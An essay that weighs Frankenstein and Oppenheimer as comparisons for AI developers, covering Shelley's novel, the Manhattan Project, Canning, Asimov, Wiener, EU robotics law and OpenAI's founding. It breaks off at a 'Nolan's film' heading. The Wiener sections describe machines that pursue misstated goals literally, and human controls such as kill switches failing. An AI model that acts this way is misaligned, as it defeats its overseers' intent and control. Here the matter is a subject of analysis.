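# Frankenstein and Oppenheimer as comparisons for AI developers

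## What happens in the two stories, and what does the comparison claim?

Commentators, film-makers, officials and AI developers themselves compare the people who build artificial intelligence to Victor Frankenstein and J. Robert Oppenheimer. In Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein; Or, The Modern Prometheus*, published anonymously in London in January 1818, Frankenstein is a student who brings a body to life and runs away from it. Oppenheimer (1904–1967) was an American physicist who directed the laboratory that designed and built the first atomic bombs. People use both names to make roughly the same point, that whoever makes a powerful new thing must answer for what comes of it, even if they cannot fully control it.

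Writers have linked both Victor Frankenstein and Oppenheimer to Prometheus, the Titan of Greek myth. Shelley subtitled her novel *The Modern Prometheus*, and Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin called their 2005 biography of Oppenheimer *American Prometheus*. The Marymount University editors of *Frankenstein* describe two versions of the myth in their notes. In the more common one, Prometheus smuggles fire to human beings and Zeus punishes him for it; in the other, he creates human beings. Oppenheimer fits the first version because he gave other people a power to use, while Victor fits the second because he made somebody. Shelley's epigraph comes from *Paradise Lost*, where Adam asks his maker whether he ever requested to be made.

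### Shelley's novel

Anyone who knows the story from the cinema will miss the laboratory assistant and find instead a creature who reads Milton.

Frankenstein opens with letters from Robert Walton, a 28-year-old Englishman who has hired a ship to sail for the North Pole. He wants glory, and he hopes to find a northern sea passage or the secret of magnetism, either of which he is certain would benefit all mankind. After ice surrounds the ship, the crew see a gigantic figure driving a dog sledge northwards. The next morning they find Victor Frankenstein, half frozen, who asks which way they are heading before he agrees to come aboard. Victor sees his own appetite for knowledge in Walton and tells him his life story as a warning. Nearly everything the reader learns about Victor therefore comes from Victor himself, who also corrects Walton's notes.

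Victor Frankenstein grows up in a happy family in Geneva, reads the alchemists, and goes to university at Ingolstadt, where he discovers how to give life to dead matter. He decides to build a man, and makes him about eight feet tall because small parts would slow the work down. He daydreams of a new species that will bless him as its creator. For nearly two years he works alone in a room at the top of the house and tells nobody. One November night the creature opens his eyes. Victor had chosen the features for their beauty, but he finds the living face unbearable and leaves the room. When the creature comes to his bedside and stretches out a hand, Victor runs downstairs and spends the night in the courtyard. The next day he returns with his friend Henry Clerval, finds the rooms empty, and claps his hands for joy. He then falls ill with a fever that lasts for months. Even after he recovers,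 he does not look for the creature or warn anyone about him.

About a year and a half after that night, Victor learns in a letter from home that someone has strangled his young brother William. Near the place where William died, Victor sees the creature in a flash of lightning and is sure at once that he has found the killer. But the authorities have arrested Justine Moritz, a young woman of the household, because a servant found William's missing miniature portrait in her pocket. Victor knows she is innocent but says nothing about the creature because he thinks people would call him mad, and Justine is executed. He calls himself the true murderer, "not in deed, but in effect".

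The creature then tells his side in a hut above a glacier near Mont Blanc, and his account fills much of the middle of the book. When he first woke, he could not tell one sense from another. He learned about fire by putting his hand in it. Villagers drove him off with stones, and he hid in a hovel built against a cottage, where he watched a blind old man named De Lacey, his son Felix and his daughter Agatha through a chink in the wall. He learned to speak by listening to them. When Felix began teaching his language to Safie, the foreign woman he loved, the creature followed the lessons and learned to read as well. He found Milton, Plutarch and Goethe's *Werter* in a lost bag. He also found Victor's laboratory journal in the clothes he had carried off from Ingolstadt, and learned from it what Victor thought of his appearance.

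All this time the creature was secretly gathering the family's firewood at night. Eventually he went in to the blind man, who heard him kindly. When the others came home, Felix beat the creature with a stick, and the family abandoned the cottage. Later he pulled a drowning girl out of a river, and her companion shot him. When he met William near Geneva, he meant to carry him off as a friend, because he thought a child would be too young to have learned disgust. The boy screamed, threatened him with the name of Frankenstein, and died in his grip. The creature himself planted the miniature on Justine.

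The creature wants Victor to make him a mate. He has already told Victor, "Do your duty towards me, and I will do mine." Now he argues persuasively that misery has made him vicious, that no one else will have anything to do with him, and that with a companion as ugly as himself he would go to the wilds of South America and trouble nobody. Victor feels for the first time that a creator might owe his creature something, and he agrees to make the mate.

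Victor is well into making the second body, on a remote Orkney island, when he stops to consider the consequences. He doesn't know what her character will be. She will have promised nothing, because he and the creature made their bargain before she existed. The two creatures may hate each other, or they may have children whose descendants could endanger the whole human race. Victor tears the unfinished body apart while the creature watches through the window.

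After that the creature takes his revenge. He kills Clerval, and then Elizabeth, Victor's cousin and bride, on their wedding night. Victor is patrolling the inn with a pistol at the time because he assumes that he himself is the target. His father dies within days. At last Victor tells a Geneva magistrate everything. The magistrate half believes him but doubts that anyone could catch such a being, and ends up soothing him as if he were ill. So Victor hunts the creature alone across Russia and onto the Arctic ice, following messages the creature leaves to keep him going, until he reaches Walton's ship.

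Walton's story ends differently. Many of his crew have died, and the rest demand that he turn south if the ice opens. Victor, who told his story as a warning against ambition, tells the sailors that only cowards would go home. Walton would rather go on and resents giving way, but he will not lead the men into danger against their will, so he agrees to turn back. Soon afterwards, as he is dying, Victor reviews his past conduct and finds nothing in it to blame. He advises Walton to avoid ambition, then half withdraws the advice because another man may succeed where he failed. After Victor dies, the creature comes aboard and grieves over the body. He says he will burn himself in the far north so that nobody can learn from his remains how to make another, but the book ends without showing whether he does.

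This is the 1818 version. Shelley revised the book in 1831, and the Marymount editors observe that she shifted much of the blame from Victor's pride to fate or chance, so readers can disagree about his guilt because they have read different editions.

### Oppenheimer's career

Oppenheimer came from a wealthy Jewish family in New York. According to the Department of Energy's history of the bomb programme, he studied chemistry at Harvard and went to the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge in 1925. He then took a doctorate in theoretical physics at Göttingen and taught at Berkeley. During the Second World War he became director of a secret laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, part of the Manhattan Project, the US government programme that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. The University of California oversaw the laboratory in partnership with the US Army, and Oppenheimer answered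 to General Leslie Groves. Unlike Victor, who had no employer, Oppenheimer worked from the start for one that had its own purpose and was trying to win a war.

The laboratory worked on two kinds of bomb. Nobody was sure the more complicated one would go off, because its explosives had to crush a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides. So the Army tested one in the desert at 5.29 in the morning on 16 July 1945, in a test Oppenheimer had code-named Trinity. The explosion equalled about 25,000 tons of TNT. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb of the Trinity design on Nagasaki on 9 August. The two bombs killed more than a hundred thousand people. In the preceding months, scientists on the project had argued about whether and how to use the weapon. Oppenheimer gave advice, but the government made the decision.

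After the war Oppenheimer was famous, and officials wanted his opinion. According to the Lincoln Daily News, he opposed nuclear proliferation and the development of the hydrogen bomb, a weapon that fuses light atoms and can be far more powerful than the bombs of 1945. But the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and in January 1950 President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue, against the advice of a committee that Oppenheimer chaired.

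In April and May 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the weapons programme, spent four weeks examining Oppenheimer's past, friends and opinions. It then revoked his security clearance, which ended his formal role in government. The Los Alamos National Laboratory attributes the ruling to what the commission treated as flaws of character, namely his association with progressive causes and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The ruling did not concern leaked or mishandled secrets. In December 2022, 55 years after his death, the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision. She wrote in the Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022) that the process had violated the commission's own regulations. His case is a problem for anyone who hopes that builders will be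 able to steer a technology from the inside once they have shown that it works, because his influence lasted about as long as his superiors wanted to hear from him.

### How the comparison argues

Calling someone a Frankenstein can be just an insult, but if the speaker draws a conclusion from the comparison, it becomes an argument from analogy. The speaker matches the parts of a familiar case (the source) to the parts of a less familiar one (the target), then infers that something known about the source is also true of the target. Here the source is the novel or the bomb, and the target is AI development.

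The psychologist Dedre Gentner gave a well-known account of the matching in a 1983 paper, *Structure-Mapping*. Her main example compares the atom to the solar system. In both, a heavy body attracts lighter ones, and the attraction makes them go round it. These relations carry over to the atom, but the sun's being yellow, hot and enormous does not. In her view, good analogies preserve connected relations, especially causal ones, and drop the surface qualities of the things related. On this account, a surface difference such as Frankenstein's grave-robbing does not weaken the comparison with AI developers.

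The philosopher Mary Hesse asked in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963) when such a comparison justifies a conclusion. She called the features of the source that the target shares the positive analogy, those it lacks the negative analogy, and those nobody has yet checked the neutral analogy. Physicists who picture a gas as a swarm of billiard balls know that molecules move and collide but have no colour, and they use the picture to guess at the rest. Such a guess is reasonable if the shared features produce the further feature in the source and no known difference interferes with that connection. Since the source and target always differ in some ways, a critic has to show that a particular difference bears on the conclusion.

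Take the sentence "AI developers are Frankensteins, so they should be held to account." Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. Victor made a powerful being whose conduct he did not control, people died, and *for that reason* he is answerable for the deaths.
2. AI developers make powerful systems whose conduct they do not fully control.
3. So AI developers are answerable for the harm those systems do.

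What the comparison implies for AI developers depends on what Victor did wrong, and the plot supports several readings. If he was wrong to make the creature at all, the argument applies to every developer, however careful, and implies that nobody should build such systems. If his fault was abandoning the creature, the argument applies only to developers who release a system and stop looking after it, not to a company that monitors, corrects and, if necessary, withdraws its system. If his fault was staying silent while Justine was executed, the argument applies to a company that knows of a danger and hides it, whatever else the company does well. Readers have long disagreed about whether the fault was making the creature or abandoning it, and the name "Frankenstein" alone does not show which one a speaker has in mind.

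Victor worked alone, while an AI company may have thousands of employees, plus investors and suppliers. Someone should still answer for the harm an AI system does, but this difference makes it much harder to say who. Another difference strengthens the analogy. The creature reasons, chooses, feels remorse and calls his own killings crimes, so he takes some of the blame on himself. If an AI system cannot bear blame, it cannot share it with its developers, which makes them more answerable than Victor.

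Nobody in the novel holds Victor to account. An Irish grand jury clears him of killing Clerval, a murder he did not commit, and when he tells a Geneva magistrate the truth, the magistrate treats it as delirium. The story may persuade a reader that Victor deserves blame, but it shows no court or regulator able to deal with him, so anyone who wants one for AI has to argue for it on other grounds.

"Held to account" can mean backward-looking responsibility, which is being answerable, and open to blame, for what has already happened, or forward-looking responsibility, which is a duty to look after what one has made from now on. Victor accepts the blame when he calls himself a murderer in effect. On the glacier, the creature mostly wants Victor to accept the duty, and asks what Victor will do for him next. A person can have one kind of responsibility without the other. On his deathbed Victor says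 he was bound to secure the creature's happiness as far as he could, adds that his duty to humanity outweighed this, and still finds himself blameless. Most parents look after their children without being at fault for anything. Blame can also remain when repair is impossible, since nothing Victor does will bring William back.

The same distinction applies to Oppenheimer's life. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki raise the question of blame. His later advice against the hydrogen bomb looks more like an attempt to carry out a continuing duty, though the government could overrule him and eventually did.

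### Four kinds of control

How responsible someone should be for a thing depends partly on how much control they had over it. That control takes at least four forms. A maker may control whether the thing gets built, how it behaves once it exists, how people use it, and how far it spreads through copying, imitation or breeding. A maker can have one form of control without another. For example, a locksmith can make a lock that works perfectly but have no say over which doors it is used on.

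On a first reading, the two stories come out almost as opposites:

| Kind of control | Victor Frankenstein | J. Robert Oppenheimer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it is built | Had it: he alone knew how, and he destroyed the second creature | Largely lacked it: he could refuse the job, but the government ran the project |
| How it behaves | Lacked it from the first night | Had it for the most part: the bomb worked as designed |
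| How it is used | Hardly applies: the creature acts for himself | Lacked it: he could advise, and others decided |
| How far it spreads | Mostly kept it, by guarding the secret and refusing the mate | Lacked it: the Soviet Union had a bomb by 1949 |

The two names are therefore poor substitutes for each other. Victor is the better comparison for a critic worried about an AI system's behaviour, who fears that it will do things its developers never intended, while Oppenheimer better suits a critic worried about its use, who fears that it will do exactly what a government or an army asks. A developer could lack control over both behaviour and use, in which case neither story covers the case alone.

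Some of the entries are less certain than they look in a table. Victor refuses to tell Walton how he made the creature, but the creature has been carrying the laboratory journal, which describes every step. At the end, the creature promises to destroy the evidence, or at least his part of it. The word "lacked" also covers two different situations. Oppenheimer took a post in which other people would decide what to do with the bomb, and he could have known this when he accepted. Victor left the room within minutes of the creature's waking, so he never found out whether he could have guided him. The blind De Lacey, who could judge the creature only by his voice, was getting on well with him.

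## How did Frankenstein become a name for inventions out of control?

Shelley's creature, who speaks in the novel, was mute in the first play to put him on a London stage. Richard Brinsley Peake's *Presumption; or, the Fate of Frankenstein* opened at the English Opera House in July 1823, according to Romantic Circles' *Plays of Frankenstein*, and the actor T. P. Cooke played the creature entirely in mime. Cooke reached into the air to catch the notes when he heard music, and in another scene he gloated horribly as he carried off the child William. Shelley saw the play and enjoyed it, writing in a letter quoted in Spooky Isles' *T.P. Cooke and O. Smith* that it "appeared to excite a breathless eagerness in the audience".

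Theatre law partly explains the creature's silence. According to an encyclopedia article on the play, *Presumption; or, the Fate of Frankenstein*, only theatres with a royal patent could stage ordinary spoken drama. The rest had to offer music, mime and spectacle, so a miming creature suited them. But the other characters in *Presumption* talk, so Peake could presumably have given the creature some lines.

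Audiences could still pity Cooke's creature, but he didn't speak, so they couldn't hear his side. In the novel, he tells Victor that a maker has duties and explains how a series of beatings turned him from gathering firewood to killing people. Without those speeches, the story is about a man who made something dangerous. The novel also leaves open whether Victor's fault was making the creature or what he did afterwards. Peake's title, Presumption, means overstepping one's place, which puts the fault in the making.

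### Canning's speech

Eight months later the story came up in the House of Commons. On 16 March 1824 George Canning, the foreign secretary, explained the government's plans for enslaved people in the British West Indies. The House had resolved the year before that slavery should end gradually. According to Hansard's *Commons Chamber*, the record of the debate, the first steps would be taken in Trinidad, which the Crown governed directly. The government would stop the whipping of women there, ban overseers from carrying whips in the fields, open a savings bank for slaves and let them buy their freedom. Canning would not go much faster, and said that if he had to choose between permanent slavery and immediate abolition, he might have to prefer leaving things as they were.

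Canning said that an enslaved man had a grown man's body and strength but "the intellect only of a child". Freeing him at once, he argued, would be like creating the creature in "a recent romance". The hero of that story builds a human form with a giant's muscles but cannot give it a sense of right and wrong, and discovers too late that he has created "a more than mortal power of doing mischief". Canning named neither the book nor its author, so he must have expected the House to recognise it.

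Canning changed the plot in ways that all help his argument. In his version, the maker tries and fails to give the creature a sense of right and wrong. Shelley's creature has one, and it torments him, though Victor leaves the room without trying to teach him. Canning also has the maker recoil after the mischief, whereas Victor recoils on the first night, when the creature has only opened his eyes and held out a hand. Finally, Canning leaves out that the creature becomes violent because of how people treat him, which supports the other side of the debate. A member of Parliament who had read the book closely could have replied that its lesson was for the slaveholders.

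The abolitionist Thomas Fowell Buxton had just interrupted to say that he wanted freedom only for the children of existing slaves. Canning thanked him for disclaiming immediate emancipation but still compared it to Frankenstein's experiment.

If the man in Canning's sentence is replaced with a machine, the sentence is close to a worry many people now have about AI, that developers will build something very capable before they know how to give it good judgement. The form of the argument isn't foolish, but it depends on the factual premise that the being in question lacks moral understanding. In 1824 that premise was false and insulting, and Canning offered no evidence for it beyond the comparison to a child. Whether an AI system lacks moral understanding is at least a real question, and anyone who uses the Frankenstein comparison has to answer it by examining the system rather than the novel.

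### From the novel to the cinema

Shelley's 1831 revision shifted blame from Victor's pride towards fate, which slightly weakened the book's case against him. But most people met the story in a theatre. A catalogue described by Romantic Circles lists ninety-six plays, including an 1887 musical comedy and a 1915 farce. James Whale's 1931 film, with Colin Clive as the maker and Boris Karloff as the creature, took its story from one of these plays, a 1927 melodrama by Peggy Webling.

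The film inherited a good deal from the stage. *Playing God*, from the archive publisher AM, notes that Peake added several things that are not in the novel and that later versions kept, including the assistant, Fritz. In Whale's film, Fritz is sent for a brain, drops the good one and brings back a criminal's. Karloff's creature, like Cooke's, cannot speak, and many viewers have found him very sad. But the film adds a new explanation for his violence, the faulty brain, which puts much less blame on his maker. In Shelley's novel, Victor used good materials, as far as anyone can tell, and the trouble came from how he and everyone else behaved once the creature was alive.

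The name also moved from the maker to the creature. In the novel, Frankenstein is the student, and the creature has no name. By the 1940s, a journalist could write "a Frankenstein" and mean the monster. The usage is a mistake, but it lets speakers call an invention a Frankenstein without thinking about its maker.

### The bomb as a Frankenstein

The radio commentator H. V. Kaltenborn applied the name to the atomic bomb on the evening of 6 August 1945, hours after President Truman announced that the United States had dropped one on Hiroshima. "For all we know," he told his listeners, "we have created a Frankenstein!" The historian Paul Boyer quotes the remark in *Fallout* (1998). Kaltenborn added that Americans must assume someone would soon use an improved version of the weapon against them.

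Newspapers around the world also compared the atomic bomb to Frankenstein's monster. The historian Andrew Rotter collects their reactions in *Atomic Aftermath*, American Heritage's extract from his history of the bomb. Some writers invoked Prometheus, Faust or the Tower of Babel, but Frankenstein's monster was the most common comparison. The *Trinidad Guardian* called the bomb a more terrible Frankenstein than "Mrs Shelley's famous creation". The *Sydney Morning Herald* warned that scientists had called up a monster which, "if unfettered, has the power to destroy its creators".

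Kaltenborn's comparison linked the novel to the bomb, and so to Oppenheimer's laboratory, long before anyone compared either of them to AI. It was an odd comparison, because the bomb had done what its designers built it to do. Nobody in August 1945 thought it would act on its own. Kaltenborn feared that other people would make one too, but the spread of his invention is the one thing Victor mostly did control. From then on, "Frankenstein" could mean either a machine that disobeys its maker or one that works for whoever gets hold of it, and these call for quite different precautions.

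The name didn't commit anyone to much blame, either. Boyer reports that about 85 per cent of Americans approved of the bombings in opinion polls, and many of them must have heard broadcasts like Kaltenborn's without changing their minds. Rotter notes that much of the foreign press attributed the bomb to "science" or "humanity" rather than to the Americans who had made and dropped it. He makes a similar point about the writers who compared it to an earthquake or a volcano, which nobody is responsible for. "Frankenstein" ought to be harder to use as an excuse, because the story has a culprit, but no particular person has to answer for the bomb if that culprit is taken to be humanity.

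### Asimov's safeguards

Isaac Asimov, the American science fiction writer, was tired of stories in which robots turned on their makers. He called the fear behind them the Frankenstein complex, and objected that a competent engineer would build safeguards into a dangerous machine. His robots therefore follow the Three Laws of Robotics. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the other two. Asimov later added a law that protects humanity as a whole and takes priority over the other three.

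Asimov's answer doesn't exactly fit any of the readings of Victor's fault. He doesn't object to making the creature, and he doesn't require its maker to care for it all its life. The maker does his duty in the design, before the creature is switched on. Asimov claims that any maker who takes the trouble can control his creation's behaviour, which is one of the four kinds of control.

Asimov's own stories are less reassuring. In *Runaround*, the story that sets out the laws, two men on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium from a pool. They give the order casually, so the second law, which requires obedience, has only a weak effect. The third law, which requires the robot to protect itself, has been strengthened because the robot was expensive. The pool is dangerous to the robot, so it runs in circles at the distance where the two laws balance, while the men run short of time. One of them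 has to endanger himself in the heat so that the first law, which requires the robot to protect humans, will override the others. The robot is following all its rules throughout, without malfunctioning or rebelling.

### Wiener's apprentice and golem

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made that kind of failure his main subject. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and in 1947 had publicly refused to share his work with a missile builder. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a 1960 article in *Science*, he argued against the belief that a machine can produce only what its maker has put into it. He cited an IBM program that learned to play checkers (draughts) from the record of its own games. After ten to twenty hours of working and training, it could beat the man who had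 programmed it.

Wiener explained the danger with a story older than Shelley's, Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*. A lazy boy enchants a broom to carry water for him. The broom does this very well, but when the tub overflows, the boy finds that he has forgotten the words to stop it, and he nearly drowns before the sorcerer comes home. Wiener's modern version is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

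Frankenstein's creature refuses to do what Victor wants, whereas the broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" has no wishes of its own and does exactly what the boy told it to. Asimov's second law, which requires robots to obey people, would therefore not have helped the boy. The first law, which forbids robots to harm people, might have helped if the broom could recognize that filling a full tub was becoming harmful. But someone would have had to explain to it what harm is, which is again the problem of specifying what we mean. Wiener advised people who cannot interfere with a machine once it is running to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...".

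Wiener didn't think an off switch was enough either. He compared the owner of a fast machine to patients who have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up because they get no signals about where their limbs are. The owner, he argued, may have every power to stop the machine without knowing that the time to stop it has come. The owner can lose control this way even if the machine has no malice, and may find out only from the results.

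Wiener returned to the theme in a short 1964 book, *God and Golem, Inc.*, which called the machine the modern counterpart of the golem, the clay figure that Rabbi Löw of Prague was said to have brought to life with incantations. In Wiener's telling, the rabbi escaped punishment for sorcery because he had convinced the Emperor Rudolf that he could be useful. The "Inc." in the title refers to Wiener's point that a modern inventor with a computing company behind him could cast black spells until doomsday at no personal risk.

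Scientific American's *As Frankenstein Turns 200, Can We Control Our Modern "Monsters"?* notes that Goethe's sorcerer returns and cancels his apprentice's spell with better magic, while nobody comes to undo what Victor has done. A reader who takes Goethe's ending seriously may conclude that more skilful technology will clean up after the clumsy kind. Wiener saw this problem and added a harsher tale, W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a couple use a charm to wish for £200 and receive it as compensation from the factory where a machine has just killed their son. Wiener wrote that magic of this sort "grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". He expected the same of learning machines. One that had learned from war games might win on points at the cost of the country's survival, if nobody had included that survival in the definition of victory.

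A post on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a major topic, *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, correctly notes that these passages closely match what the forum's members had been discussing. If the fear is that an AI system will pursue a badly stated goal, the sorcerer's apprentice is a better comparison than Victor, though the apprentice is less well known.

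Wiener also doubted that makers could rely on building in safety beforehand. A failsafe device makes a machine break down harmlessly, as when a failing pump empties itself instead of exploding. He thought such devices were useful against dangers that engineers already understood, but of very little value against those nobody had recognised. He was also suspicious of the people who most wanted automatic machines. He believed that one of their motives was to avoid responsibility for a terrible decision by handing it to a device that seems objective and that nobody fully understands. On this view, a maker can half want to lose control, as Victor seems to when he claps his hands for joy at finding the creature gone from his rooms.

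Wiener's argument recalls Canning's view that enslaved people were too childish to be free, but it reverses the worry. Wiener thought slavery contradicted itself, because the owner wants a slave who is both intelligent and completely obedient, and cannot fully have both. He imagined a clever Greek slave running the affairs of a duller Roman master. He expected people who wanted intelligent machines as servants to run into the same contradiction, which no list of laws removes.

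### The European Parliament's resolution

Both traditions appear in the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution of 16 February 2017. Its opening recital mentions Frankenstein's monster, along with Pygmalion, the golem of Prague and Karel Čapek's robots, as evidence that people have long fantasised about building intelligent machines. SCL's *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein* (2017), from the technology-law press, raised the question of whether the nineteenth or the twenty-first century had inspired the legislators.

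The joke is a little unfair, because the monster plays no part in the resolution after the first recital and the drafting was ordinary committee work. *European civil law rules in robotics*, a study for the legal affairs committee, traces the resolution to a 2015 working group and a draft of May 2016. The resolution makes more serious use of Asimov. Under a later recital, his laws must apply to the people who design, produce and operate robots, rather than to the robots themselves, because nobody can turn the laws into machine code.

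The Parliament's main concern was who should pay when a robot caused harm. Under existing law, an injured person could usually recover damages if the robot's act could be traced to a manufacturer, owner or user who should have foreseen and prevented it. The members feared that a robot that learned from its own experience would behave in ways no one had foreseen, leaving the victim with nobody to claim from. They asked the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, to draft a directive and choose between two approaches. Under strict liability, a victim has to prove only the damage and that the robot's harmful functioning caused it. Under the resolution's "risk management" approach, liability falls on whoever was best placed to reduce the risk, whether or not that person was careless.

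The resolution also proposes that a robot's trainer should bear more of the human responsibility the more the robot can learn or act by itself, and the longer its training. That is roughly the reverse of the popular Frankenstein story, in which the creature's independence makes its maker helpless. But if responsibility grows with the length of the training, Victor, who gave his creature no training, would bear little responsibility by that measure, and a careless developer might too.

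To ensure that money was available for compensation, the members suggested compulsory insurance like that for cars, a fund for cases that no policy covered, and a public register of robots. Dentons, a law firm, noted that the accompanying code of conduct provided for final human control, for example through emergency kill switches. Wiener's example of the patient who cannot feel his limbs raises a fair objection to relying on such switches.

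The proposal that drew most attention was to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" in the long run, responsible for making good any damage they cause. The Parliament only asked the Commission to consider this, as one of several options. Companies are already legal persons in this sense and can owe money, although they have no feelings. But the option would have given makers a way to avoid responsibility for what they had made, which is the temptation Wiener described. The Parliament insisted in the resolution that, at least for the present, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot.

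The Commission could refuse the request as long as it gave reasons. *Civil law rules on robotics*, an early reply in The Parliament Magazine, pointed out that EU law on machinery and product safety already applied to robots. The Commission never proposed electronic personhood. It proposed a directive on liability for AI in 2022, but withdrew it in 2025 when the member states and the Parliament could not agree. A revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software as a product. A person injured by an AI system can therefore claim compensation from its maker without proving carelessness, but must still show that the system was defective.

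## How did AI developers come to be compared with Oppenheimer?

Sam Altman proposed a Manhattan Project for AI eight years before the film *Oppenheimer* came out. On 25 May 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, he emailed the idea to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and his answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk replied that the idea was "Probably worth a conversation". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange from the court file of Musk's later lawsuit against Altman.

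People have since compared AI developers to the builders of the atomic bomb for at least three purposes. Developers may use the comparison to confess that they could be making something terrible. Outsiders may use it to warn the developers, or to warn everyone else about them. Speakers of either kind may use it to claim that the work is important, because the bomb changed the world and anything like it presumably will too. One remark can serve several of these purposes, and listeners don't always recognize the one the speaker intended.

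### Altman and the founding of OpenAI

Altman's email reads mostly like a recruitment plan. He thought he could hire many of the top fifty or so people in the field, pay them as a start-up would, and have a nonprofit hold the technology so that it belonged to the world. He also promised to support regulation. He took from the Manhattan Project the picture of brilliant people hurrying to beat a rival, with Google in the place of Nazi Germany. He left out the army, the secrecy and the war, and he proposed shared ownership, whereas the US government had kept the bomb for itself.

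The email also contains a version of the replaceability argument, the claim that taking part in a harmful project makes no difference because someone else would do the work. Altman didn't call the project harmful, but he wondered whether it could be stopped, which suggests he didn't think it was safe.

A month later he sent Musk a five-point plan, which a collection of trial exhibits on Hugging Face describes as the earliest full pitch for what became OpenAI. The plan proposed seven to ten founding researchers and a board of five. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

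Musk's lawyers later gave a less flattering account of the first email. They wrote in their complaint, which HackerNoon's *Elon Musk Alleges OpenAI Was a Bait and Switch Scheme* reprints, that Altman was "sensing opportunity" and offered the nonprofit to win Musk's backing. This is one side's view of the other's motives. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the court dismissed Musk's claims in 2026 after an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, which by then was valued at $852 billion. Altman and Musk ended up fighting over the promise that the technology would belong to the world, which was also what most distinguished Altman's plan from the real Manhattan Project.

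In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founding scientists, wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, another founder. His letter is the nearest thing to a confession in these early papers, though it doesn't mention the bomb. The four were negotiating over a new company, and Sutskever and Brockman feared its structure would let Musk end up with sole control of AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can). They admitted they had been careless. Success had seemed too hubristic to plan for, so "we have not been seriously considering the implications of success". They also admitted that the hope of making money within two or three years had been driving their decisions. Musk replied that he had had enough.

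Altman returned to the Manhattan Project in a 2019 interview with the New York Times. According to Fox Business' *Tech giant Sam Altman compares powerful AI research to dawn of nuclear warfare* (2023), which relays the newspaper's account, he called it a "project on the scale of OpenAI — the level of ambition we aspire to". This was a bold claim to importance for a young company, and it made OpenAI the standard of comparison. He also paraphrased Oppenheimer as saying that "Technology happens because it is possible", which is roughly the argument of the 2015 email, now attributed to a famous physicist. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, used to borrow a similar line from Oppenheimer.

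### Rhodes's book

The people building AI were also reading about the atomic bomb. Their favourite source was Richard Rhodes's Pulitzer-winning history, *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986). The computer science blog Windows on Theory published *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* in 2023. In the podcast episode *Richard Rhodes — The making of the atomic bomb*, released shortly before Nolan's film, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel told Rhodes that his book had become "a cult classic in AI", and Rhodes said he hadn't known.

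Patel's explanation was that AI researchers see their own field in how the story unfolds. The book begins with scientific hints, such as Leo Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction. A neutron splits a uranium atom, which releases two or three more neutrons, and these split further atoms. Rhodes says that after about eighty rounds, the explosion can destroy a city. AI researchers have scaling laws, formulas fitted to past results that predict how much a model improves as it gets bigger. They extend the curve until it reaches something like human intelligence, and Patel guessed that they "must be at page 400 in their minds".

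But the physicists had firmer grounds for their forecast, because they could measure what happened when a uranium atom split and calculate from there. A scaling law mainly forecasts how well a model will predict the next piece of text, and people still have to judge what abilities will come with that improvement.

Even the physicists' numbers could be badly wrong. Rhodes told Patel that two refugees in England calculated in a 1940 report that a bomb would need about a pound of pure uranium-235, when the true figure is about 125 pounds. They were still right that a country could build one. So a forecast may be far off on the details and still be dangerous to ignore.

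The book also shows what a race is like for the people in it. Rhodes explained that the Americans and the British didn't know how far the Germans had got, because they could find out only through a spy or an insider. AI companies can at least try one another's released products, but not their unreleased models, so some of the same uncertainty remains.

Rhodes responded to the comparison with a caution, saying that he and Patel must talk later about unintended consequences, which might also be the title of his next book. He thinks the bomb was "essentially inevitable" once physicists understood fission, a view that will appeal to readers who think the same about AI. But he added that the work might not have gone so fast without the war and the fear of a German bomb. In his view, people had more control over the speed of the project than over whether anyone would ever build a bomb.

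Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, used to give every new employee a history of the atomic bomb. VandeHei (2026) reports this in *How to think about the AI gods*, in a summary of the journalist Kevin Roose's 2026 book *The AGI Chronicles* and his interviews about it. The gift can serve as a warning, but it also shows new employees that their employer considers the job extremely important.

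Amodei's hero is Szilard, to whom he has compared himself. Szilard urged other physicists to keep the chain reaction secret, drafted the letter from Einstein to President Roosevelt that helped start the American bomb programme, and later fought to restrain the bomb's use. His example would understandably appeal to someone who fears the technology he is building. But Szilard never ran the project, and he failed to stop the bombings. As head of his company, Amodei has far more control over what it builds than Szilard had over the bomb. He is therefore closer to Oppenheimer, or even to General Groves, and has less excuse than Szilard if things go badly.

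VandeHei thinks Amodei believes he is building the bomb and has to finish it before the reckless do, though VandeHei finds it unclear whether "the reckless" means China or Altman. In 2015, Altman saw Google as the company to beat. Each developer seems to have a different rival in mind as the equivalent of Germany in the race to build the atomic bomb.

### Nolan's film

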